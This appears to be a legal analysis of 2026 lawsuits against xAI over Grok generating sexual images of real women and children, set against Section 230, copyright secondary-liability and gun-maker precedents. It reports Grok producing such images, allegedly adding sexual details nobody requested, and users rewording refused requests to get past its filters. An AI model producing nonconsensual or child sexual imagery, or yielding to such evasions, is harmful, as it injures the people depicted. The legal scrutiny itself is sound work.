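St. Clair is an influencer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children. She alleges that Grok produced sexually explicit images of her, some of them from pictures of her as a child. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) quotes her accusation that xAI has "chosen to willfully turn a blind eye". That accusation would fit a knowledge standard, but she does not need to prove it for her design claim.

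*Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the adults' class action combines eleven claims. Jane Doe, the lead plaintiff, posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. More than a hundred people saw it before X removed it on the third day. A bikini picture may fall outside statutes on intimate images, but claims for negligence and defective design do not depend on how those statutes define an intimate image. Doe's difficulty is that her injury is mainly emotional, although she also alleges about five hours of lost pay. For the defamation claim, her lawyers ask whether Grok posted the pictures "knowing they were false", but the court would have to ask what people at xAI knew.

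Three Tennessee teenagers brought the minors' suit. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser rely partly on Masha's Law, which lets people sue over certain federal sex crimes committed against them when they were children. The plaintiffs have to prove the elements of the crime, which usually include knowledge, but only to the civil standard of proof. The man who made the pictures allegedly used another company's app that sent his requests to xAI's servers. In July the plaintiffs also sued Stability AI, alleging that the app relied on Stability's image tools. If the app used both companies' models, the teenagers will have to show which model made their pictures.

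Their trafficking claim looks weaker. The man allegedly exchanged the pictures for sexual images of other children, so the plaintiffs can argue that he received something of value for them. They would still have to explain how a fabricated picture involves a commercial sex act.

Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a separate class action from August 2026, which alleges that xAI reuses Grok's abusive outputs, including CSAM, as training data. If that is true, xAI could not blame the user for that reuse. But the plaintiff would probably still have to show that someone at the company knew what the reused data contained.

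Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's AI companies on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. They mainly argue that the companies told the public about safeguards that were missing or did not work. The states do not have to show that xAI helped anyone to commit a crime. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the maximum penalty for each wilful violation as $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. In Oregon, a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was a violation. Baltimore had brought a similar case in March under a city ordinance.

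The states will have to persuade a court that a policy of "zero tolerance" for child exploitation is a promise about how well the company's filters work, since it may only describe what the company forbids its users to do. The January announcement about technical measures is more clearly a statement of fact. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports Virginia's allegation that the announcement was misleading because users could still make the images on Grok's separate app and website. xAI can answer that the announcement was about Grok's account on X.

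Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, is suing in the High Court over images that include a video of her "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault". She blames the way xAI designed and trained Grok. In its defence, dated 29 October 2026, xAI says it removed the video and other images that broke its terms. It argues that reasonable viewers would recognise the remaining pictures as fictitious, so she has no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. That argument would give people less protection the more outlandish a fake is, even though a fake can humiliate them when nobody believes it.

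xAI also denies breaching data protection law, partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". In British law, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is liable for damage from a breach unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. xAI therefore has reason to argue that the users made the important decisions, whatever it knew about them.

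### What xAI allegedly knew, and when

The table draws on Berger Montague, on the minors' lawyers, on the City of Baltimore's *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026) and on Hendrix's account of a letter from state attorneys general.

| Date | Alleged event | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2025 | A senior employee wrote on X that xAI "urgently" needed people for its safety team, 11 days before Grok Imagine's launch | Suggests that xAI knew it was short of safety staff, but not what tests would have found |
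| August 2025 | Grok made topless videos of Taylor Swift for a reporter who had not asked for nudity | Public notice that the model would undress real people |
| 31 December 2025 | Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and commented "Perfect" | Suggests that he knew of the trend, but not that he knew of pictures of children |
| January 2026 | The attorneys general of 35 states demanded that xAI act | A direct warning about Grok, not about image models in general |
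| February 2026 | xAI reported a request by Jane Doe 4's stepfather | Knowledge of one particular user, if an employee reviewed the request |

The plaintiffs' most useful documents may be the standing instructions that xAI wrote for Grok and published. According to Virginia, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. Berger Montague quotes another instruction that Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless its policies specified otherwise. The instruction about "teenage" and "girl" is better evidence of a conscious choice than any news report, because someone at xAI evidently thought about requests that mention girls and decided how Grok should interpret them.

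The same complaint acknowledges, however, that a separate safety instruction prohibited Grok from creating CSAM, even if fictional. Berger Montague found no equivalent instruction about fake images of real women. The documents are therefore stronger evidence that xAI accepted sexual images of adults than that it accepted CSAM. This difference would matter under a standard like the one in *Knoller*.

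Oregon also relies on reports to NCMEC. Silverman recounts that xAI and X Corp. together sent 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, after Grok Imagine's launch on X. The timing suggests that Grok contributed to the increase, but it may not explain all of it, because the reports cover every kind of suspected child exploitation on the companies' services. Oregon adds that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI had sent since the start of 2025, because the rest lacked necessary information. Sending many such incomplete reports shows that a company knew about a problem, but it doesn't give the police much help in solving it.

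Nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children that the Center identified were still public on X a week or more later. That proves little about X's knowledge unless someone had told the company about those particular posts.

### Jane Doe 4

Jane Doe 4, a woman in her twenties from Wyoming, joined the minors' suit in July. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports her allegation that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos from one photograph, taken when she was about 11. xAI allegedly sent NCMEC a single tip about her case, in February 2026, after the stepfather asked for an image of several men raping her. The tip included none of the abusive images. She alleges that officials also asked xAI several times for his IP address, which could have helped identify him, and that xAI failed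 to supply it.

The tip may matter more to her case than the number of pictures. If an employee reviewed the February request, xAI had specific knowledge of what this user was doing and would struggle to explain any picture it made for him afterwards. The earlier pictures are weaker evidence of knowledge, since perhaps nobody at the company had seen them. Her lawyers can argue that xAI was negligent in making those, because a careful company would have noticed thousands of sexual edits of one child's photograph. This argument is strong because software can easily recognise repeated use of the same file.

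xAI's thin report may not have broken the federal reporting law. NCMEC itself wrote in March that many companies leave out useful information because the law does not require it. But complying with a reporting statute does not prevent a jury from finding that the company was careless.

The plaintiffs' lawyer says police told Jane Doe 4 that her stepfather chose Grok because it responded to his prompts more readily than other models. If Jane Doe 4 can prove this, it would weaken any argument that he would have obtained the same pictures from a competitor.

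### xAI's answer and its suit against a user

xAI blames the users. In a statement that Silverman quotes, the company said that the people responsible had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had promptly tightened its protections. It described classifiers, programs that screen every prompt before Grok makes an image and check every output afterwards.

In July 2026 xAI sued one such user, Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had already arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* reports that the company accuses him of opening several accounts under false names and using misleading prompts to turn ordinary photographs into explicit images. xAI says Grok refused his requests and he kept changing them to get around its moderation. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued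 Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) explains that the company wants Harwood to cover the cost of his victims' lawsuits under an indemnity clause in its terms of service.

The suit supports xAI's claim that it had safeguards, but suggests that a persistent amateur could defeat them by rewording his requests. A victim's lawyer would ask for the record of refusals and why they did not prompt xAI to stop Harwood sooner. The false names may partly explain the delay. The indemnity clause can only shift costs between xAI and Harwood, who may be unable to pay. It gives xAI no defence against a victim, who never agreed to it.

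xAI says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent NCMEC 73,604 reports, which led to at least 244 arrests. Like any record of bans, these figures show both enforcement and awareness of the problem. They are also hard to reconcile with Musk's post in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, unless the reports concerned other material or came later.

Harwood's alleged methods were very different from what users did on X in January, when they typed instructions such as "Remove her clothes" and Grok often complied. A company cannot plausibly describe those requests as aggressive circumvention. Virginia also alleges that users openly traded prompts to get past Grok's limits and that the companies were slow to respond.

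The paywall of 8 January gives the plaintiffs evidence of a financial motive. Berger Montague alleges that users who asked Grok to undress women received a message that they could "subscribe to unlock these features". The wording resembles the wholesaler's encouragement of Dr Tate in *Direct Sales*, but Grok may have sent the same message to anyone who asked for a picture of any kind.

Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the plaintiffs, says that every other major AI company used safeguards that xAI refused to adopt. But Michigan Public reports that Google and OpenAI also updated their image tools in 2025 in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis. Both companies' chatbots refused the request "put her in a bikini" by July 2026, but xAI can still argue that bikini edits were not unusual in 2025. That argument would not excuse nudity or pictures of children, and under *The T.J. Hooper*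 a court could find the whole industry careless.

### Section 230 and pictures that a model makes

The American suits also have to deal with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. X would ordinarily be protected when a user uploads a photograph, but the parties dispute who created the picture that Grok posted in reply.

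The plaintiffs argue that xAI created the images, because they did not exist until the company's model made them. Baltimore's lawyers call Grok "the creator of these images, not merely a passive tool", and St. Clair makes the same argument. If they are right, Section 230 does not apply, because nobody else provided the content.

xAI could reply that the user chose the photograph and asked for the nudity. Courts usually ask whether a service contributed materially to whatever makes the content unlawful, and a neutral tool that carries out a user's choices does not. The maker of a word processor, for example, is not the author of a threatening letter.

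The comparison fits an image model poorly, because the writer of the letter chooses every word, whereas Grok's user types a short request and the model generates the body. xAI's position is weaker still where Grok added the sexual element itself, as it allegedly did with Taylor Swift. Asato says the company has admitted rewriting users' requests to add graphic details. xAI's argument is stronger where a user described the picture in detail, although the model still made it.

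A federal court in California has accepted similar reasoning about AI-generated advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), investors alleged that fraudsters had used Meta's AI tools to write and illustrate advertisements for a share scam. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool needed the fraudsters' input, but wrote that the resulting text "is still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. By that reasoning, Section 230 would not protect xAI from claims over making an image, though it might still protect X from claims over recommending it.

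*Bouck* is a limited precedent. The judge assumed the investors' allegations were true, and in June he dismissed their suit because federal securities law barred it. The plaintiffs in the Grok cases face no such bar, but other judges do not have to follow his view of Section 230.

The same ruling addressed Meta's claim that an automated system, not a person, had reviewed the advertisements. The judge replied that Meta could not plead ignorance because it had "tasked some software program with doing the first pass". If other courts agreed, xAI could not easily say that nobody had noticed 7,000 pictures of one child that its own classifiers had checked. On his blog, Goldman criticises the judge for treating a difficult question superficially. A classifier that passes an illegal picture has failed to detect it, which looks more like evidence of a bad filter than of knowledge.

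Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal prosecutions, but courts have generally refused to extend that exception to civil suits based on the same crimes. The minors' claims under Masha's Law therefore depend on the argument that Grok's pictures are xAI's own content. The states' claims are less exposed to a Section 230 defense where they concern what the companies said about their safeguards.

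The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) affects how long a company must defend such a suit. Meta had tried to appeal immediately after a trial judge refused to dismiss some claims that its platforms were addictive to young users. On 10 August 2026 the appeals court held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, so Meta had no automatic right to appeal before final judgment. The decision was not about generative AI, but it means that if a federal judge in California rejects xAI's Section 230 defence, the company will normally have to continue with the case unless the courts give special permission for an early appeal. It would then have to hand over internal documents, which plaintiffs need if they have to prove what xAI knew.

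### Rulings so far

By early December 2026, no court appeared to have issued a reported decision on a motion to dismiss in any suit over Grok's sexual images. No court had ruled on whether the pictures are xAI's own content, whether Grok is a product or whether xAI was at fault.

| Date in 2026 | Case | Ruling | Bearing on the merits |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | St. Clair's suit | The judge refused an immediate order against xAI and asked why the case should not move to Texas | Provisional at most |
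| July | St. Clair's suit | The judge refused to delay the move to Texas | None |
| 30 July | Adults' class action | The plaintiffs may stay anonymous | None |
| 31 July and 4 September | xAI's suit against Minnesota | The judge refused to suspend the state's ban on nudification technology | Provisional at most |
| Late September | Adults' class action | The judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas | None |

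In January the New York judge in St. Clair's case turned down her request for an immediate order but told xAI to explain why she should not have one, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026). Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports that in July the judge found she was unlikely to succeed in her petition to an appeals court against the transfer, a finding that concerned only where the case should be heard.

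xAI has also sued St. Clair in Texas, claiming that she broke the AI company's own terms of service by suing it in New York. She calls this "jurisdictional bullying". In August the company asked the Texas court to let its suit continue (as reported in Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*).

In the adults' class action, the judge let the plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms because they reasonably feared harm and retaliation, according to Kim (2026) in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. xAI then asked him to move the case to Texas or pause it during related criminal proceedings. According to KQED, the company argued that three of the four plaintiffs had clicked "Got it" on a notice about X's terms, which direct disputes to a federal court in northern Texas. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had not shown which sign-up screen each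 plaintiff saw. The judge refused both requests, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports.

The location of a lawsuit could affect its outcome, because courts in Texas do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's ruling on early appeals. A plaintiff who never used X, such as the girl in the example, has not agreed to its terms and so could more easily choose where to sue.

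Minnesota's AI nudification ban took effect on 1 August. The day before, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused xAI an emergency order in *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison* (2026), noting that the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office reports in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) that the judge denied a second request because the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". The judge also thought that a company in real fear of irreparable harm would have sued sooner. The rulings keep the ban in force during the lawsuit but do not settle whether it is lawful.

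## What secondary copyright liability requires

The courts hearing the Grok cases can look to copyright law for guidance on when a supplier is liable for what its users do. American courts have dealt with that question in copyright cases for more than forty years, because video recorders, file-sharing programs and internet connections have lawful uses but also help people copy without permission. Their latest ruling strongly favours suppliers, and AI companies accused over abusive content are likely to cite it.

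The US Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, so the courts developed two forms of secondary liability. A company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if it did not know about the infringement. Contributory liability, for contributing to someone else's infringement, depends on the company's state of mind. The U.S. Supreme Court defined that state of mind in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), relying mainly on two of its earlier decisions.

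### From the Betamax to Grokster

Sony introduced the Betamax, a home video recorder, in 1975. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* recounts that Disney and Universal were among the companies that objected, because customers were recording their programmes and films from television. A lower court held Sony liable because it found that infringement was the machine's main or most conspicuous use.

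The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Sony v. Universal* (1984). It held that recording a programme to watch later at home was lawful, so the Betamax was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses" and Sony could sell it to the public. It found no precedent for holding a seller liable merely because the seller should have known that some customers would copy unlawfully. The word "capable" protects suppliers broadly, since a product could have substantial lawful uses even if most of its customers broke the law.

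*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned two companies whose software let people share files directly between their computers. The software had lawful uses, but the Court held that a jury could find the companies liable because they had set out to attract infringers. They had advertised to people who used earlier infringing services, and their income depended on heavy use of the software. They had also declined to filter out infringing files. The Court treated this as further evidence of intent, but said that failing to prevent infringement would not be enough for liability without other evidence of intent.

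### Cox v. Sony

Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to share music unlawfully. Cox responded with warnings and temporary suspensions, and a subscriber could lose all service after 13 notices. It cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also had statements from Cox employees who did not want to lose subscription income by acting on the notices. Cox replied that its system had stopped 98% of the infringement reported to it.

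A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, or about $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which includes Virginia, upheld the finding of contributory liability because Cox had gone on serving subscribers it knew to be infringers. On 25 March 2026 all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that this was wrong. Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways:

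- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, such as marketing its service for that use.
- **Tailoring.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Cox had not encouraged anyone to infringe, and internet access has many lawful uses. Its warnings and suspensions helped its defence because they were evidence that it discouraged piracy. Liability therefore requires purpose, which can be proved in only two ways, and showing that a provider continued its service after learning of infringement is not one of them.

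Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had no good reason to limit liability to two grounds. *Grokster* had expressly left room for other common-law rules, and she would have applied those on aiding and abetting, which sometimes let a court infer intent from knowledge. For example, someone who gives a man a gun, certain that he will shoot somebody, may have intentionally aided the shooting even if he did not want it to happen. In her view, Cox was not liable because the notices it received identified only an internet connection, so it could not tell whether the infringer was the subscriber, another member of the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

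She also objected that the majority's rule would leave internet providers with little use for a defence Congress gave them in 1998. The defence covers providers that have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, but they have little reason to rely on it if they can knowingly serve infringers without liability. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could even sell a connection to a customer who admitted that a rival had cut him off for piracy. Thomas answered that the 1998 law created new defences and did not impose liability on anyone.

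If the copyright rules applied to the example of the girl, the two opinions could lead to different results. Once the moderator has read the complaint, the app company knows which account is making the pictures and can read each request. Under the majority's rule, the company could keep serving the neighbour unless it had encouraged him or its app had no substantial lawful use. Under Sotomayor's approach, a jury might infer that the company intended to help him, because it has the specific knowledge that Cox lacked.

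### The same facts before and after Cox

Before *Cox*, many courts held a supplier liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. In the Second Circuit, which includes New York, even constructive knowledge was enough, according to *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025), a post on the AI copyright lawsuit blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The law professor Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the *Cox* majority seemingly rejected the standard of knowledge plus material contribution.

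The *New York Times* and the *Daily News* relied on the old standard when they sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT's users were infringing their copyright by getting it to reproduce their articles. Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025) reports that the *Times* supplied hundreds of pages of examples. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein held that these examples, with allegations of "widely publicized" infringement by users, were enough to let the contributory claim proceed. The newspapers did not have to allege that OpenAI wanted its users to copy articles.

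After *Cox*, OpenAI argued that the same allegations could not show intent. The *Times* gave up the claim without contesting this, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) quotes the order that followed in August. Stein dismissed the newspapers' material-contribution claims against OpenAI and Microsoft with prejudice, so they cannot bring them again. He also refused to let them add new theories against Microsoft because they had not shown good cause. He dismissed another publisher's claims, Ziff Davis's, about newer models such as GPT-5 without prejudice, so Ziff Davis can still revive them.

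Because the newspapers conceded, Stein did not have to decide whether their evidence could satisfy *Cox*. But the concession suggests that even these determined claimants saw no point in arguing. A complaint about an image model would have the same weakness under this rule if it relied on hundreds of abusive pictures and wide press coverage, which show knowledge but not encouragement.

### Claims that have survived

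Claimants have done better when they could point to something the company built or advertised. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA* (May 2026), authors alleged that NVIDIA gave its customers scripts for downloading and preparing a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA replied that the scripts belonged to a general toolkit for building AI models. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) reports that the court looked at the scripts instead of the whole toolkit. The allegation that the scripts had no purpose except to speed up infringement was enough for tailoring. Supplying the code could also be inducement, since advertising is only one way a company can encourage infringement.

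Advertising was central to *Disney v. MiniMax*, also decided in May. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued the operator of Hailuo AI, a service that generates images and short videos. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), MiniMax had promoted Hailuo with generated pictures of the studios' characters and paid Instagram users to do the same. The law firm Offit Kurman adds that MiniMax sponsored tutorials on making videos of the characters, including one of Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park. The judge held that the studios had adequately alleged inducement.

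Other rulings are harder to reconcile with *Cox*. In *Grecco v. Twitter*, decided six days later, a photographer alleged that the platform had ignored more than 100 notices about his pictures. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) reports that his claims survived because the company Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The law firm concludes that *Cox* does not protect wilful blindness to specific infringements. Lower courts may be moving toward that view, but the *Cox* majority wrote that liability cannot rest only on knowledge and insufficient action, and ignoring a notice does not obviously encourage infringement. Another judge let a contributory claim against Meta proceed without citing *Cox*, and much of his analysis concerned Meta's knowledge, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Meta’s motion to dismiss Entrepreneur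 Media’s contributory infringement claim* (2026).

All four rulings came at an early stage and rest on untested allegations. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims in lawsuits* (2026) predicts that most contributory infringement claims against AI companies will fail, because general models have so many lawful uses. The post reports that Advance Local Media and its fellow publishers had dropped theirs, even though a judge had accepted in November 2025 that the AI company Cohere might have induced infringement by advertising its model as a way to get news (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss*, 2025).

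A pending dispute over the image generator Midjourney may show how much encouragement contributory liability requires. Midjourney asked a California court in July 2026 to reject the contributory claims of Disney and other studios. The studios answered that *Cox* still allows claims over intentional promotion, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Midjourney argues that liability requires "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement, which it says the studios have not alleged (MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026)). No ruling appears to have been reported by early December.

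### Three image products under the Cox test

If a court applied the same test to abusive images, the result would depend heavily on how the company presented its product.

| Product | Did the company encourage abusive use? | Does the product lack substantial lawful uses? |
|---|---|---|
| A general image model with weak filters | No, unless its advertising or instructions invited such use | No |
| A model advertised for undressing people | Probably, if the advertisements suggest using photographs of people who have not agreed | Arguable, because some adults may want nude pictures of themselves |
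| A general model with a promoted sexual mode | It depends on the people and uses shown in the promotion | No for the whole model; arguable for a feature that undresses people in uploaded photographs |

The supplier of the general model would win even if it had received thousands of complaints. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) suggests that claimants might still find evidence against an AI company in its product design, marketing and internal messages. An email proposing to leave a loophole open because it attracts subscribers would help claimants much more than additional complaints would.

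For the undressing app, inducement is the claimant's safer argument. A claimant who relied on tailoring would have to show that consensual use is insignificant, and the owner could dispute that by pointing to even a modest number of paying customers who edit pictures of themselves. A claimant who relied on an advertisement inviting customers to "undress any classmate" would not have to show this, because encouraging abuse is enough for liability even if the product has lawful uses.

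The promoted sexual mode is the hardest of the three cases. A company that advertises it with invented characters is promoting lawful adult material. If its advertisements show a recognisable actress without her consent, or its tutorials explain how to use a colleague's photograph, the case looks more like *MiniMax*. The company would also have to have encouraged the particular wrong at issue, so advertising nude pictures of adults would not by itself show that it encouraged CSAM.

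Under *Nazemian*, claimants can narrow the question by treating a "remove clothes" button as the product and ignoring the rest of the app. The button is still not quite like NVIDIA's scripts as the plaintiffs described them, since a consenting adult can use it lawfully. A model trained specifically to make CSAM would fail the tailoring test however the product is defined.

*Cox* did not change vicarious liability, which could be a greater danger to a company that runs its own image service. The authors who sued NVIDIA lost their vicarious claim, at least provisionally, because they had not shown that NVIDIA could stop customers from using pirated books or that access to the dataset attracted customers. A hosted app can block any request, and its undressing feature may be what attracts subscribers. But outside copyright, vicarious liability mostly concerns employers and others who direct someone's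 work, so a victim of abusive images could not easily rely on the copyright version.

### Getty's claim that a model is an infringing copy

In English law, "secondary infringement" instead covers a company's own dealings with unlawful copies, such as importing them. The fault standard is lower than in *Cox*. The company must have known or "had reason to believe" that the article was an infringing copy, so constructive knowledge is enough.

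The photo agency Getty Images used this rule against Stability AI, the developer of the image model Stable Diffusion. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd* reports that Getty abandoned its claims over training after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK. Getty argued instead that the model was itself an infringing copy. According to Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026), Getty reasoned that making the model in Britain would have infringed copyright.

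The High Court rejected the claim on 4 November 2025. The law firm CMS says the court accepted that an AI model could be an "article", but found that Stable Diffusion did not contain infringing copies of Getty's photographs. Stability would therefore have won this part of the case whatever it knew about the training data. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, saying that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on the issue (High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Burges Salmon expects the appeal to depend largely on whether a model must store a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. No judgment appears to have been reported.

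A similar question could arise if police found a model trained on CSAM and prosecutors argued that the model file was itself an illegal image. The High Court's reasoning would help the defence if the file stored no pictures, although the statutes are worded differently. Section 46A of the Sexual Offences Act, once in force, will largely avoid the problem because it concerns the tool's purpose, not whether the file contains an image.

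### Whether the copyright rule suits abusive content

The best argument for using the *Cox* rule is that liability for knowledge alone can drive lawful technology off the market, a concern much like the one about lawful books in *Smith v. California*. The Supreme Court's reluctance to hold passive suppliers liable is not limited to copyright, since it took a similar view of generic services in *Taamneh*, under an anti-terrorism statute.

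However, the majority's reasoning in *Cox* was specific to copyright. The majority started from a statute that does not mention secondary liability and declined to go beyond the Court's own precedents. Other legislatures have set their own standards. Under California's AB 621, for example, recklessness is enough. *Cox* also does not govern claims for negligence or a defective product, because neither is a form of secondary liability.

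Image companies also do more than Cox did. The Court stressed that internet providers know little about how customers use their connections and cannot directly control that use. An image app receives the photograph and the request, and makes the picture. Even in copyright law, that difference may let a claimant avoid *Cox* by suing the company as a direct infringer, which requires no proof of intent. The judge in *MiniMax* let the studios' direct claim over Hailuo's output proceed. In Europe, an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. A victim of abusive images could argue, as the Grok plaintiffs do, that the company made the picture.

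The harms also differ. A copyright owner can license a copy, and money is usually an adequate remedy for an unlicensed one. No licence could make the picture of the nine-year-old lawful, so blocking it prevents no legitimate use. The concern about deterring lawful technology therefore applies only to innocent pictures that the company's filter blocks by mistake. The comparison with copyright is closer for sexual images of adults, because their lawfulness usually depends on consent.

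The fear of chilling lawful technology is also weaker once a company knows about a particular account. Disconnecting a Cox subscriber may cut off the internet for a whole household or university residence because of one person's piracy, whereas if the image company closes the neighbour's account, only he loses access to its app.

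## What firearms cases say about makers of misused products

Firearms cases are the closest American precedent on lawful products that buyers use to commit crimes against strangers. Shootings and abusive images both injure people who had nothing to do with the sale. Gun makers and suppliers of image models also know that some of their customers will be criminals.

### Negligence claims before 2005

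One of the leading early cases began when a friend shot Stephen Fox and left him permanently disabled. According to LexPlug's *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp*, nobody recovered the gun, and the friend had apparently bought it from the trunk of a car. Fox and relatives of people killed with handguns sued gun manufacturers for careless marketing and distribution. Hausman reports that a jury found 15 of 25 manufacturers careless and awarded Fox $3.95 million. It held three of them liable in proportion to their shares of the handgun market, which totaled about 12%.

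In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp.* (2001), the New York Court of Appeals held that gun makers owe the public no general duty to market and distribute guns carefully so that criminals do not get them. The court reasoned that such a duty would let too many people sue, and that a gun usually passed through a distributor, a dealer and perhaps several illegal sellers before it was used in a shooting. New York sometimes imposes a duty to control another person's conduct, mainly where the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim puts it in the best position to prevent the harm. The makers had no such relationship with Fox, a plaintiff, or the friend who shot him.

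The court left open the possibility that a maker would owe a duty if it kept supplying a distributor that it knew, or had reason to know, was regularly selling into the illegal market. Fox had no evidence of that, and the Second Circuit applied the ruling against him in *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek* (2001).

According to a later New York opinion, which Syfert and Casemine reproduce, Connecticut's highest court dismissed a nuisance claim because the harm was too remote from the makers' conduct, while a Massachusetts judge let the City of Boston's suit go ahead.

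### The federal shield and its exceptions

Congress stopped most of these suits with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (2005). The Act bars civil claims against licensed gun makers and sellers for harm from the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. It has six exceptions. The Hennepin County District Court, in its *Order Denying Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (2025), quotes the three that matter most here.

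| Exception | Fault the claimant must prove | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent entrustment | The seller knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person it supplied was likely to use the gun dangerously | Covers claims against sellers, and depends on what the seller could tell about that person |
| Breaking a law on selling or marketing guns | The maker or seller broke the law knowingly | The violation must be a proximate cause of the harm |
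| Defective design or manufacture | None under the Act itself; state law sets the test | Covers only death, physical injury and property damage, and fails if the shooting was a deliberate crime |

The limit on design claims removes most of their value to crime victims. If someone commits an offence by deliberately firing the gun, the Act treats the shooting as the sole proximate cause of the injury, even if the maker could easily have foreseen it. A similar rule for AI would defeat the girl's design claim against the app company, because the neighbour committed a crime by making the picture.

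Negligent entrustment would help her more. The small company had no reason to suspect the neighbour when he signed up, but it did after its moderator read the complaint. Each picture it made for him after that resembles a gun sale to a buyer the shop knows is dangerous.

Lawyers call the exception for broken laws the "predicate exception" because the claim depends on an underlying, or predicate, violation of a statute. It is the most important of the three, partly because it may allow other claims to proceed too. The Hennepin County judge held that if one claim fits an exception, the whole case may proceed, including negligence claims that the Act would otherwise bar. A federal judge in Texas disagreed, reasoning that this would allow claims Congress meant to exclude.

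### Mexico's suit against the gun makers

Mexico relied on the predicate exception to sue seven American gun makers, alleging that they had aided and abetted illegal sales to traffickers who supplied Mexican drug cartels. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in June 2025 in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of the opinion.

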